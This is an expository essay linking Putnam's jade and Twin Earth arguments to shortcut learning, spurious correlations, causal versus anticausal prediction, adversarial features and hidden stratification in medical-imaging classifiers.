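# Surface features and hidden causes in the categories learned by classifiers

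## What is the jade problem, and how does it arise for a trained classifier?

A classifier is a function, learned from labelled examples, that assigns a category to each input. The labels give the right answer only for those examples, and many different rules fit any finite set of them. Some of these rules depend on how members of the category look, and others on what makes them members. Two such rules can give the same answers for every labelled example but different answers for a new input.

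Philosophers of language encountered the same difficulty with ordinary words. A child learns "water" or "tiger" from a few samples and then applies the word to things that nobody pointed out. The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to, including cases not yet met, and philosophers ask whether the look of the samples or their inner make-up determines it. Jade is a difficult case for either answer because the samples that people had called jade turned out to have two different make-ups. The jade problem is the question of how a category extends beyond its samples when those samples don't settle what determines its extension.

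### One name, two minerals

In a short passage of *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam wrote that the word "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, whose microstructures differ markedly and yet produce the same textural qualities. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, NaAlSi₂O₆. Nephrite is strictly a rock, made of matted fine fibres. These are mostly tremolite, Ca₂Mg₅Si₈O₂₂(OH)₂, and less often actinolite, in which iron replaces some of the magnesium. *Broken Bangle* (Liu, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) gives these formulas and also reports that some green stones that gemologists had taken for pure jadeite are intergrowths of jadeite with one or two related minerals. Putnam's count of two minerals is therefore a simplification.

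Jadeite and nephrite have similar but not identical surface features. Both are extremely tough, and the American Museum of Natural History notes in *"Jade" By Any Other Name* that neither breaks easily under a hammer. But nephrite has a waxy lustre, while fine jadeite looks almost glassy, according to Hughes, Leelawatanasuk and colleagues (2012) in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*.

The name "jade" came to cover both stones through a series of confusions. In the sixteenth century, the Spanish in Mesoamerica believed that a green stone prized by people there was a remedy for pains in the side, and called it *piedra de yjada*, stone of the flank. French writers later turned *l'ejade* into *le jade*, and English took the word from French. Latin writers had meanwhile rendered the Spanish phrase as *lapis nephriticus*, and in 1758 the Swedish mineralogist Axel von Cronstedt shortened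 that to "Nephrit", as Hughes and colleagues recount from the philosopher Ian Hacking's history of the word. In the 1840s, the French chemist Alexis Damour analysed a white "oriental jade" and found an amphibole, the mineral group that includes tremolite. In 1863 he analysed bright green pieces that soldiers had looted from the Summer Palace outside Beijing, found a different mineral, and named it jadeite. By the museum's account, Damour did not establish until 1881 that the Mesoamerican stone was also jadeite. Nephrite had therefore ended up with a name that Europeans first coined for jadeite.

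Putnam also remarked, apparently wrongly, that the Chinese do not recognise a difference between the two. Nephrite had been China's classic carving stone for thousands of years when green jadeite began to arrive in quantity from Burma under the Qing dynasty. Liu and colleagues write that the Chinese understood the jadeite to be a different material and gave it its own name, *fei cui*. Gem-trade firms sponsored their book, in which they campaign for *fei cui* to replace "jadeite". But the philosopher Joseph LaPorte, who had no such stake, agrees with them on this point and used the history to attack Putnam's whole theory.

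### Twin Earth and the three outcomes

Putnam had developed that theory using the example of water. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ, which nobody could tell from water at normal temperatures and pressures. In 1750, before modern chemistry, an Earth speaker and a Twin Earth counterpart could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings about what each called "water". Putnam held that their words nevertheless had different extensions, H₂O for one and XYZ for the other, and concluded that what is in a speaker's head does not determine what the speaker's word applies to.

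Samples largely determine what the word "water" applies to. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means, roughly, that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as this. To be the same liquid, two samples must share their important physical properties. These are normally structural, though Putnam held that which properties are important depends on people's interests. It may take any amount of scientific work to find out whether two samples share them, so a speaker can use the word correctly for a lifetime without knowing what condition something must meet to be water.

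The samples may not share a structure, and Putnam allowed for three outcomes. If they have one hidden structure in common, that structure generally decides membership, so XYZ is not water even if it tastes the same. If they have two, as with jade, the word covers two kinds. Putnam wrote that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, it would have been correct to speak of two kinds of water. If the samples have so many structures that none stands out, surface characteristics decide membership. Putnam's medical examples show that a speaker may know little about which outcome applies. The cases that doctors called tuberculosis turned out to share a cause. Some other diseases turned out to be clusters of symptoms with no common cause, and for multiple sclerosis the question was still open in 1975.

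LaPorte objects that the samples do not decide even this much. Neil Levy sets out the argument in a 2004 review of LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*. The Chinese word for jade had referred only to nephrite. When jadeite appeared, craftsmen who knew nephrite intimately saw at once that it was a different stone, which put them in the position of Earth travellers on Twin Earth. After a period of uncertainty, they extended the word to jadeite anyway. LaPorte concludes that the word had been vague all along, and that extending it and refusing to extend it were both permissible. Some gem names were extended in this way and others were not. "Topaz" began as a word for a yellow stone and spread to blue stones with basically the same structure, while "ruby" continued to apply only to red stones.

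Levy was not fully persuaded. If the Chinese distinguish the two stones, then calling both "jade" may refute Putnam no more than calling koalas "bears" does. The history is also a problem. *Yù*, the Chinese word that English speakers translate as "jade", covers agate, turquoise and lapis lazuli as well, and Liu and colleagues list turquoise and a feldspar-rich rock among the traditional "four great jades". If they are right, the word never referred only to nephrite, and the craftsmen barely had to extend its meaning to include jadeite. *Yù* then seems to fit Putnam's third outcome, a word applied to stones for their beauty, toughness and polish, whereas English "jade" fits the second.

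How much this damages Putnam's theory depends on how much he was claiming. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, calls LaPorte's criticisms interesting, but argues that Putnam never believed in essences and came to reject the idea that water is necessarily H₂O. A theory that loose is compatible with a community deciding to keep one word for two structures, as English speakers did with "jade". According to a review of LaPorte's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the experts decided that jade was two natural kinds, and the public went on using the word as before. Everyday "jade" may then be a leftover name for a mixture, which is close to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's view, or it may name a common-sense kind in its own right, useful for predicting how a stone will carve and wear.

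### Two rules that agree on every training picture

A trained classifier also starts from samples under a name. Each example is a pair: an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, and a label $y$ that a person has attached to it. Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It picks, from a family $\mathcal{F}$ of possible functions, the one with the lowest average error on the pooled examples:

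$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how bad it is to answer $f(x_i)$ when the label is $y_i$. In practice, training only approximates this minimum. Developers set aside some labelled examples before training and measure accuracy on them afterwards. This held-out test helps detect a function that has only memorised its training examples.

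A standard example in machine learning shows a failure that the test cannot detect. Suppose the training set holds 500 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 500 of camels, all on sand. One rule classifies by the shape of the animal. Another classifies by the color of the ground, with green for cow and yellow for camel. Both rules make no errors on the thousand pictures, so the average in the formula is zero for each and ERM does not favor either. Held-out pictures from the same collection do not separate the rules, because every cow in them also stands on grass and every camel on sand. A million more pictures would not help either, because no sample from a source, whatever its size, can separate two rules that differ only on inputs that never occur in that source.

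Then someone photographs a cow on a beach. The shape rule gives "cow" and the ground rule gives "camel".

In machine learning, an environment is a set of data gathered under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital or in one country. The beach picture is out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from conditions that differ systematically from those of the training data. The ground is a surface cue, an observable feature that goes with the category in the samples but does not make anything a member of it. An animal is a cow because of its biology, the hidden cause that also produces its shape. The shape rule also relies on something other than the hidden cause, namely one of its effects, so it would classify a realistic enough plastic cow as a cow.

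### How far the likeness goes

The training pictures correspond to the samples that a speaker points to, and the label corresponds to the word. On Earth in 1750 every sample of water was both H₂O and watery to look at, just as every cow in the training set was both cow-shaped and on grass. In each case two candidate rules agree until an example fits only one of them. Twin Earth keeps the surface the same and changes the hidden structure, so it is closer to a camel on grass than to the cow on the beach, which keeps its hidden structure but loses the usual surface. Putnam allowed for the cow's case too, noting that a thing may belong to a natural kind without having the kind's superficial characteristics.

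As with jade, a training set may contain two hidden causes under one label, a possibility the cow example leaves out. There is then no single underlying structure that a better rule could capture. The average error does not indicate which of Putnam's three outcomes a given training set represents.

The analogy breaks down because a trained classifier can't mean what a speaker can. A speaker in 1750 could intend "water" to cover whatever has the same nature as a sample at hand, and leave it to later chemistry to find out what that nature was. The classifier is a fixed function of its inputs, so if a lake of XYZ and a lake of H₂O give the same pixels, it gives them the same label. Putnam's two speakers refer to different substances even though their internal states match, whereas two classifiers with the same parameters compute the same function on both planets. One can still call the classifier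 wrong about XYZ, because its output label is a word that people already use and have a standard for, but nothing in the function refers to that standard.

Deference to other speakers helps determine what a word applies to. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms, because he relied on other speakers who could make the distinction. A classifier that cannot separate elms from beeches gives them the same label. People also treat mistaken samples differently from ERM. Someone who accidentally points at a glass of gin and says "this is water" does not want the definition to stand, whereas ERM gives a mislabelled picture the same weight as a correctly labelled one.

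A speaker who has doubts can also get a different kind of evidence. When Hughes and colleagues bought white "nephrite" pebbles in a Guangzhou market, the low prices made them suspicious, so they sent the stones to laboratories. Of seven pieces photographed together, three were nephrite and four were glass. The nephrite had a specific gravity of 2.95 and the glass 2.53; the average for jadeite is 3.34. A classifier with density among its inputs could learn to sort all three materials, but one given only photographs can use only the differences visible in them.

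### Causes, correlations and interventions

A structural causal model makes the informal term "hidden cause" precise. It is a set of equations for how each variable is produced from its direct causes and noise. Noise stands for everything the model leaves out. In our example, the variables are the region $R$ (pasture or desert), the animal $A$ (cow or camel) and the ground $G$ (grass or sand).

$$R := N_R, \qquad A := f_A(R, N_A), \qquad G := f_G(R, N_G)$$

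Suppose half of all pictures are taken in pasture and half in desert. In pasture, the animal is a cow 95 percent of the time and, independently, the ground is grass 95 percent of the time. In desert, the same odds hold for camels and sand. The animal and the ground are correlated because the region influences both, though neither influences the other. Only 9.5 percent of pictures with sand show a cow, and a rule that labels grass pictures "cow" and sand pictures "camel" is correct for 90.5 percent of all pictures.

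An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose someone covers the ground with sand everywhere, so that $G := \text{sand}$ whatever the region. Sand had been good evidence of a camel, but adding it doesn't change which animals are there. Half of them are cows, so the ground rule, which now predicts "camel" every time, is right only half the time.

The animal's shape would be a fourth variable in the model, caused directly by $A$. Spreading sand does not change the equation for shape, so a rule based on shape keeps its accuracy. Swapping a cow for a camel changes the shape but not the ground. Many changes of environment are in effect unplanned interventions of this sort. When a herd wanders onto a beach, for example, the equation for $G$ is no longer the one that produced the training pictures.

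## What makes a cue superficial, and who decides?

In the cow example, almost everyone would agree that the ground is a superficial cue and that the animal's shape is a better guide. It is harder to say why, since shape doesn't make an animal a cow either. Perhaps the ground is superficial because the people who built the classifier wanted to know about animals, because its link with cows breaks when a herd moves to the beach, or because it plays no part in causing the label "cow". The ground is superficial by all three criteria (purpose, stability and causation), but in other cases a cue can be superficial by one criterion and not by another.

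### What the sorter wants to know

Putnam called importance "an interest-relative notion", so which properties matter depends largely on the speaker's purpose. In one conversation "water" means the chemically pure liquid, and in another it means whatever fills Lake Michigan. If a liquid resembles water but has a different chemical makeup, as Putnam's imaginary XYZ does, someone who uses it as water may call it water. If explorers on Mars found animals that looked just like tigers but had a silicon-based chemistry, whether to call them tigers would depend on the context. But Putnam set limits, calling a sense of "lemon" that covers anything with a lemon's look and taste "extremely deviant". He based these judgments on his own sense of English, not on a survey of speakers.

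In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so they had fewer white pixels. A rule based on shape, pixel count or position would have worked, and the data didn't determine which one the network was meant to learn. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted the label.

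Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut, one that does well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. They intended the network to use shape, but they grant that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Shape would be the surface cue for someone who wanted to know how much white ink each picture needs, because that depends on the pixel count.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Disguised Queries*, the visible features turn out to matter more than the hidden one for some purposes. A factory worker sorts blue, furry, egg-shaped objects called "bleggs" from smooth red cubes called "rubes". The worker then learns that bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium, both of which are useful to industry. Color and fur now seem to be mere signs of the metal inside. But about 2 percent of normal-looking bleggs contain palladium. These belong in the rube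 bin if the factory is after the metal. Yet nearly all bleggs also glow in the dark, and the ones with palladium glow about as often as the rest:

$$P(\text{glow} \mid \text{look}, \text{metal}) \approx P(\text{glow} \mid \text{look})$$

Anyone who wants to predict the glow should therefore go by appearance and ignore the metal. Yudkowsky concludes that "Is this object a blegg?" can stand in for different questions on different occasions, and that nobody would have a reason to care about the answer if it didn't stand in for one. Similarly, a jade carver can treat jadeite and nephrite as one material if toughness is all that matters for a job, but a mineralogist has to distinguish them.

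I think what a classifier should predict depends on what somebody wants to know, but that doesn't settle which evidence to trust.

The factory needs vanadium, and 98 percent of the objects that look like bleggs contain it. Whether the worker can still rely on appearance next year depends on where the bleggs come from, which can't be worked out from the factory's purpose.

### Links that hold and links that break

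In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Their proposed training method looks for correlations that stay the same across environments. By this standard, a blegg's color is a good cue as long as the supply doesn't change.

Statisticians use "spurious" differently, to describe a correlation that is not causal but arises by coincidence or because a third variable influences both of the others. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with the moon, whose phase affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night. Altering the tide would not change the moonlight, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense. But it probably reflects a stable natural pattern, and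 a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well.

Judging cues by their stability requires someone to choose which conditions count. Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation had to hold under every possible distribution of data, every correlation would be spurious, because some distribution would break it. Arjovsky and colleagues define their environments broadly enough to mention one in which someone switches off the Sun, but a cow classifier doesn't need to work there. The choice of conditions still depends on the classifier's purpose, and developers and users may choose differently.

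People have good reason to reject some correlations even when they are stable. Online abuse targets minority groups so often that a mention of such a group is a real and lasting sign of toxic text, but a filter that relies on this sign will penalise innocent posts that mention these groups.

Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers, analysed 65 of them in depth, and found that machine-learning researchers rarely discuss causes directly. Instead, researchers call a correlation spurious for one of four reasons: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalise, a person would not use it, or it does harm. All four reasons apply to a pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal token that technicians place on patients before an X-ray. They conflict for a résumé-screening program, because imitating human recruiters more closely may also mean reproducing more of their prejudices.

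Whether a cue is relevant depends on choices people made earlier. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a person holding up a fish. The photograph is labeled "tench", and the person in it is irrelevant only because the 1,000 available labels do not include "angler" or "person".

People choose the label and the conditions, but once they have chosen, whether the metal token predicts pneumonia at the next hospital is a matter of fact. Bell and Wang therefore go a little too far in concluding that spuriousness depends on the observer.

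### Where the label came from

If a cue is superficial whenever it doesn't cause the label, too many cues count as superficial, though this standard seems more objective. Suppose the label records an animal's species. The species causes the animal's shape, but no pixel in the photograph causes the label, so the shape is as superficial a cue as the grass in the background.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, distinguish causal prediction, which goes from a cause to its effect, from anticausal prediction, which goes from an effect back to its cause. Their example of anticausal prediction is handwriting. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention moves the hand that produces the image, so the class causes the image.

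The direction matters because of an assumption that they make about mechanisms: the process that turns a cause into an effect does not depend on how common each cause is. When the input $X$ causes the label $Y$, that process is $P(Y \mid X)$, and there is no reason for it to change when the mix of inputs changes. When $Y$ causes $X$, the process is $P(X \mid Y)$, and a classifier needs the reverse:

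$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}$$

A feature's predictive value changes with $P(Y)$. Suppose a shadow appears on 90 percent of X-rays of patients with a tumour and on 10 percent of X-rays of patients without one. At a clinic where half the patients have a tumour, a patient with a shadow has a 90 percent chance of having a tumour. At a clinic where one patient in ten has a tumour, that chance is 50 percent. The tumour produces the shadow in the same way at both clinics, so the shadow is unlike the metal token. But a crude stability test that rejected every feature whose predictive value varied would reject both.

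Schölkopf and colleagues tested a prediction of their assumption. Unlabelled inputs give information about $P(X)$. In causal prediction, this should reveal nothing about $P(Y \mid X)$, so unlabelled inputs should not help. In anticausal prediction, they may help. The researchers reanalysed published results, including those for 31 regression datasets, which they sorted by causal direction before the analysis. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven anticausal datasets ($p = 0.0156$) and usually made little difference in the nine causal ones ($p = 0.65$). Classification results were similar, but one collection contained only one causal dataset and another only three. The sorting was also subjective, so support for the prediction is modest. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) mentions similar results for natural language.

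In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalled that machine-learning classifiers more often seemed to solve anticausal problems. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which a fictional graduate student, Eric, argues the opposite. He considers most image classification causal, because people looked at the pictures and then wrote the labels, which the classifier has to imitate. Dataset builders often ask several people to label each picture, which brings the label closer to a fixed function of the pixels. If annotators work in the same way everywhere, $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same everywhere too. His friend Irma infers that this is why ERM does so well on such tasks, but then thinks of a case where the input is an X-ray and the label comes from a biopsy of the same patient, not from someone looking at the X-ray.

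Both views can be right, because they concern different labels. Suppose someone means to write a 7 but it looks like a 1. If the label records what the writer intended, it is 7, and the image is its effect. Readers who label the image by what they see will call it a 1, and in that case the image causes the label.

When people label from pictures alone, then, appearance may be the correct criterion. A classifier that labels a realistic plastic cow "cow" gives the same answer an annotator would. A photograph of a lake of XYZ should likewise be labeled "water". If the developer wanted only living cows, the fault is in the labels, and a better training method cannot fix it. Labels can also differ from what the developer wanted when people label answers as true or harmful.

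The ground is a superficial cue for recognising a cow because, unlike the animal's shape, it mostly doesn't cause the annotator's label. Annotators will still write "cow" if the grass in a photograph is replaced with sand, but not if the cow is replaced with a camel. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but that missing context affects people's answers much less than a network's.

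Eric's argument also doesn't show that ERM will find the right answer for the cow on the beach, since a stable $P(Y \mid X)$ means only that there is one. Irma concedes that, without further knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the range of its training inputs.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Annotators' labels can also correlate with features of a picture that no annotator notices. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier mislabel them. In a well-known case, a network labelled a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

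Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such alterations exploit real regularities in the data. They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a number to each input. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary has made the worst permitted change $\delta$:

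$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the robustness condition is non-robust. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) does not distinguish between robust and non-robust useful features, because using either kind lowers the training error. Ilyas and colleagues remark that, to a classifier, a tail or ears are no more natural than any other equally predictive feature.

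To test whether non-robust features are enough for classification, they altered each ordinary training picture slightly until a trained network assigned it to some other target class, and labeled it as that class. A person would see, say, a dog labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the new network scored 63.3 percent when they picked the target classes at random, compared with 95.3 percent for a network trained normally.

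In a harder version, they gave every class the label of another, fixed class, so that all the dogs might be labeled "cat". A network that learned to go by the visible animal would then give wrong answers on the ordinary test pictures. The new network still scored 43.7 percent, well above the 10 percent expected from guessing.

Buckner (2020) reports in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, and in a shorter published version, that researchers sceptical of the conclusion largely replicated the experiments. One objection is that the first network had learned from correct labels and passed that knowledge on through the alterations. According to Buckner, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only non-robust features could have carried the knowledge. A later challenge, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), concerns whether patterns extracted from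 supervised models are real, useful features.

These patterns are surface cues by the annotator's standard, since altering them does not change the label a person would give. The answer could be different if the label came from a biopsy. If a pattern in an X-ray reliably tracked the tumour, it would hardly matter that no radiologist could see it. Geirhos and colleagues similarly point out that developers in medicine may want to improve on human performance rather than copy it.

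Buckner compares the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future time $t$ or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", much as every training picture fits both the shape rule and the ground rule. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice properties, such as green, that had helped their ancestors survive. People do not notice non-robust features. But Quine also expected mature sciences to outgrow the intuitive sense of similarity, so his argument does not rule these features out.

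Buckner suggests that some predictive cues may be artefacts, systematic patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, when engineers approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots near the jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal there. An artefact can therefore predict well on new data without being a property of the thing under study. High accuracy on held-out pictures cannot rule out that a cue is an artefact. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of how such patterns arise before they can decide which ones to use.

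### Whether accuracy shows that there are two kinds

In *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, Ward (2026) argues that researchers should not conflate supervised classification with scientific classification. Scientists are sometimes tempted to treat a classifier's success as evidence that its labels mark real kinds, and Ward examines this in the dispute over whether there is a male brain and a female brain. Ward traces the dispute mainly to conflicting assumptions about what it takes to establish two types of brain, and less to disagreement about the data. Using theories that treat natural kinds as clusters of properties, Ward argues that male and female brains are not natural kinds.

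A supervised classifier learns from labels that somebody has supplied, and high accuracy shows only that something in the inputs correlates with those labels. A network might learn to separate one photographer's cows from another's by the color balance of their cameras, but this wouldn't mean there are two kinds of cow. Low accuracy doesn't show that two kinds are the same, either, since a classifier might fail to separate nephrite from jadeite in poor photographs even though they are different minerals.

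Ward thinks that some unsupervised methods, which look for groups without using labels, might help identify natural kinds if researchers apply them with caution. The groups these methods find still depend on what someone chose to measure. For example, photographs of the Guangzhou pebbles might well produce different groups than measurements of their density would.

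## What happens when one label covers two hidden causes?

Ward warned about people who see two kinds behind a pair of labels when there may be only one. Jade presents the opposite problem, because the label is correct for every piece but covers two minerals. A model trained on such a label may have learned about only one of them.

### Kim's argument and Fodor's reply

In 1992, Jaegwon Kim used jade to argue that some generalizations can't be trusted however many examples support them. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found every one green. Normally each green piece would be a reason to expect the next one to be green, and philosophers call a generalization that gains support this way projectible. But suppose the records show that all the pieces were jadeite, which is one of the two minerals called jade. The other is nephrite. As Livi (2021) explains the argument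 in *Fodor, Kim e l'autonomia delle scienze cognitive*, the evidence supports "jadeite is green" but not "nephrite is green". "Jade is green" combines these two laws, and evidence for one doesn't support the other.

Kim argued that jadeite and nephrite have different microstructures, and that a mineral's other properties largely depend on its microstructure. This was a reply to the objection that any category can be split in two. Emeralds, for example, are either African or non-African, but Kim held that they are all alike in the way that matters, so green African emeralds are still evidence about emeralds in general.

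Kim used jade to make a point about psychology. Jerry Fodor had argued in the 1970s that a mental state such as pain can have very different physical bases in different creatures, so psychology can't be reduced to physics. Kim replied that if pain has such varied physical bases, it is like jade, and findings about human pain give no reason to expect the same of a Martian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Fodor answered in 1997 that jade and pain are different sorts of property. Jade is disjunctive, meaning that to be jade is just to be one mineral or the other. Pain is multiply realized, meaning that different mechanisms can produce the same state, with its characteristic causes and effects. Fodor held that evidence about pain carries over from one mechanism to another.

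One of Fodor's favorite examples was Gresham's law in economics, which says that bad money leads people to hoard good money. Money can be metal, paper or an electronic record, which have little in common physically. *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (Loewer, 2009) quotes Fodor admitting that he has no idea why such varied processes "converge on stable macro-level properties". Loewer finds it immensely implausible that such laws exist over and above the laws of physics. But economists can have good evidence for a regularity without knowing how physics produces it, and a classifier needs only the regularity.

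Suppose a developer trains and tests a model on jade that is 95 percent jadeite. Kim's argument implies that the model's test score is evidence about jadeite and very little else. Fodor would agree, because he too thought that jade was not projectible. He and Kim disagree about which other categories are like jade. If a label names something that works the same way whatever it is made of, a model trained mostly on one subtype has a fair chance of classifying the other correctly. The developer can't tell which situation applies without testing the model on the rarer subtype.

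The philosopher Ned Block took a position between the two, which seems more useful here. He argued that whether evidence carries over depends on the property. Some properties are shared because a selection process favored them, and others are peculiar to one physical make-up. People valued jade partly for its toughness, so a model that learned from jadeite which carvings survive a fall might do well on nephrite, but one that learned jadeite's density would be wrong about every piece of nephrite.

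### How an average hides a subtype

A single accuracy figure conceals this kind of failure. If subtype $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the cases and the model's accuracy on it is $a_k$, the overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_k p_k\, a_k$$

If one subtype makes up 90 percent of cases and the other 10 percent, a model that is always right on the common subtype and right half the time on the rare one has an overall accuracy of $0.9 \times 1.00 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.95$. A model that is 95 percent accurate on both subtypes has the same overall accuracy. If the two subtypes are equally common at the next hospital, the first model drops to 75 percent and the second stays at 95. Worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the subtype where a model does worst, distinguishes the two models (50 percent against 95), but calculating it requires knowing which cases belong to which subtype.

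Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when a label in a dataset covers distinct subsets that nobody has labeled separately. For instance, a "lung cancer" label covers both solid and subsolid tumours, which differ in appearance and clinical importance.

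One way to find subtypes that a classifier handles poorly is to have a doctor list the subtypes in advance and label them in the test images. Researchers did this for a network that detected hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. It caught 98.1 percent of the 643 fractures overall, but 91.1 percent of the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0 percent of the 38 subtle ones.

A classifier can also do worse on a common subtype than on a rare one. The researchers also trained a network on 13,942 X-ray cases of limbs, labeled only "normal" or "abnormal", and tested it on 714 more. Its overall AUC, the chance that it scores a random abnormal case higher than a random normal one, was 0.91, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. For images with metal hardware, which made up 11 percent of the abnormal cases, the AUC was 0.98, presumably because a metal plate is easy to see.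 For degenerative joint disease, which made up 43 percent, it was 0.76. The signs of this disease are subtle, and the network had also learned from bad labels, since the original labels marked only 60 percent of these cases as abnormal.

The best-known example concerns collapsed lungs. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air trapped around the lung, and the tube shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist went through the errors of a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labeled the drains in the test set. Of the collapsed lungs there, 80 percent had one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without, while the overall figure of 0.87 matched the published result for this kind of model. (With the same comparison images for both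 groups, the overall figure should have been about 0.91, so the comparisons probably differed somewhat.)

Patients with a drain are already being treated. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Strictly speaking, this differs from the jade case because both groups have a collapsed lung, and the drain is a surface cue that most patients in the class happen to share. But the average hides the failure in the same way.

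### Searching for subtypes inside the model

Labeling subtypes by hand is slow, and a doctor can only label the ones that someone has thought of. A clustering algorithm can do part of the search. A network turns each image into a list of numbers just before it gives its answer, and images that it treats alike have similar lists. The algorithm then groups similar lists without using subtype labels. A person still has to look at the groups and work out what the images in each one have in common.

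Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version of the method on the images of collapsed lungs. In a cluster where the network made many errors, 17 percent of the images had drains, compared with 84 percent in a cluster where it made few. The method failed to separate the limb X-rays by metal hardware, which appeared in 29 percent of the high-error cluster and 26 percent of the low-error one.

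Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a method named George in *No Subclass Left Behind*. Standard clustering often missed small groups, which are often the ones a model fails on. George therefore splits each class into more clusters than seem necessary and discards those that look spurious. It then trains a second model to do well even on the remaining cluster where it performs worst.

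One test used pictures of land birds and water birds, 95 percent of them on a matching background. George reliably found a cluster that contained at least 91 percent of the water birds on land, but these made up only about a fifth of the cluster. The rest were mostly water birds on water. The clusters were more useful for showing that the network had a serious weakness, though they understated it. An ordinarily trained network had an accuracy of 97.3 percent overall, 76.8 percent on the worst cluster, and 63.3 percent on the worst actual subtype.

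George also found an unexpected subtype. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, about half of the benign lesions were photographed with a brightly colored patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70 percent of runs, George split the benign lesions without a patch into further clusters, including one in which at least 77 percent of the lesions had needed a biopsy. The network's AUC was 0.957 overall and 0.875 on the biopsied lesions.

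There is reason to expect clustering to separate two subtypes of a class when the network is much less accurate on one of them. The network computes its answer from its internal numbers, so if the subtypes looked exactly alike in those numbers, it would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the numbers differ, and Sohoni and colleagues show that a larger gap means the subtypes are easier to separate. But a network that has learned to answer "jade" for both minerals could be right about every stone while treating the two identically, in which case clustering would never reveal that there are two.

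More recent work has concentrated on subtypes missing from hospital records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that a model's failures often don't match the information developers have about patients, and proposes a method, CAPRA, for finding subgroups when that information is missing. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that a subgroup that differs only in a nuisance variable, such as how a machine took the image, may not form a cluster, because training encourages networks to ignore such variables.

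Sohoni and colleagues' argument implies, though, that a difference that has vanished completely from the internal numbers can't be causing extra errors. A more realistic worry is that slightly blurred X-rays of sick patients end up among the X-rays of healthy ones. Clustering might then pick out a group of mistakes without indicating that blur caused them.

### Are the clusters natural kinds?

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects the structure of nature and not just human interests. In 2023, the philosopher David Watson claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds "via clustering algorithms, or something very much like them". Tom Sterkenburg objected that a clustering algorithm needs a rule for measuring how different two items are, and that choosing this rule is the substantive part of identifying the kinds. Sterkenburg also argued that there is no agreed standard for successful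 clustering, citing a mathematical proof that an ideal clustering algorithm is impossible. Watson replied that the choice of rule is part of the algorithm, and that researchers can at least test whether clusters generalise and whether they remain stable when the data are resampled.

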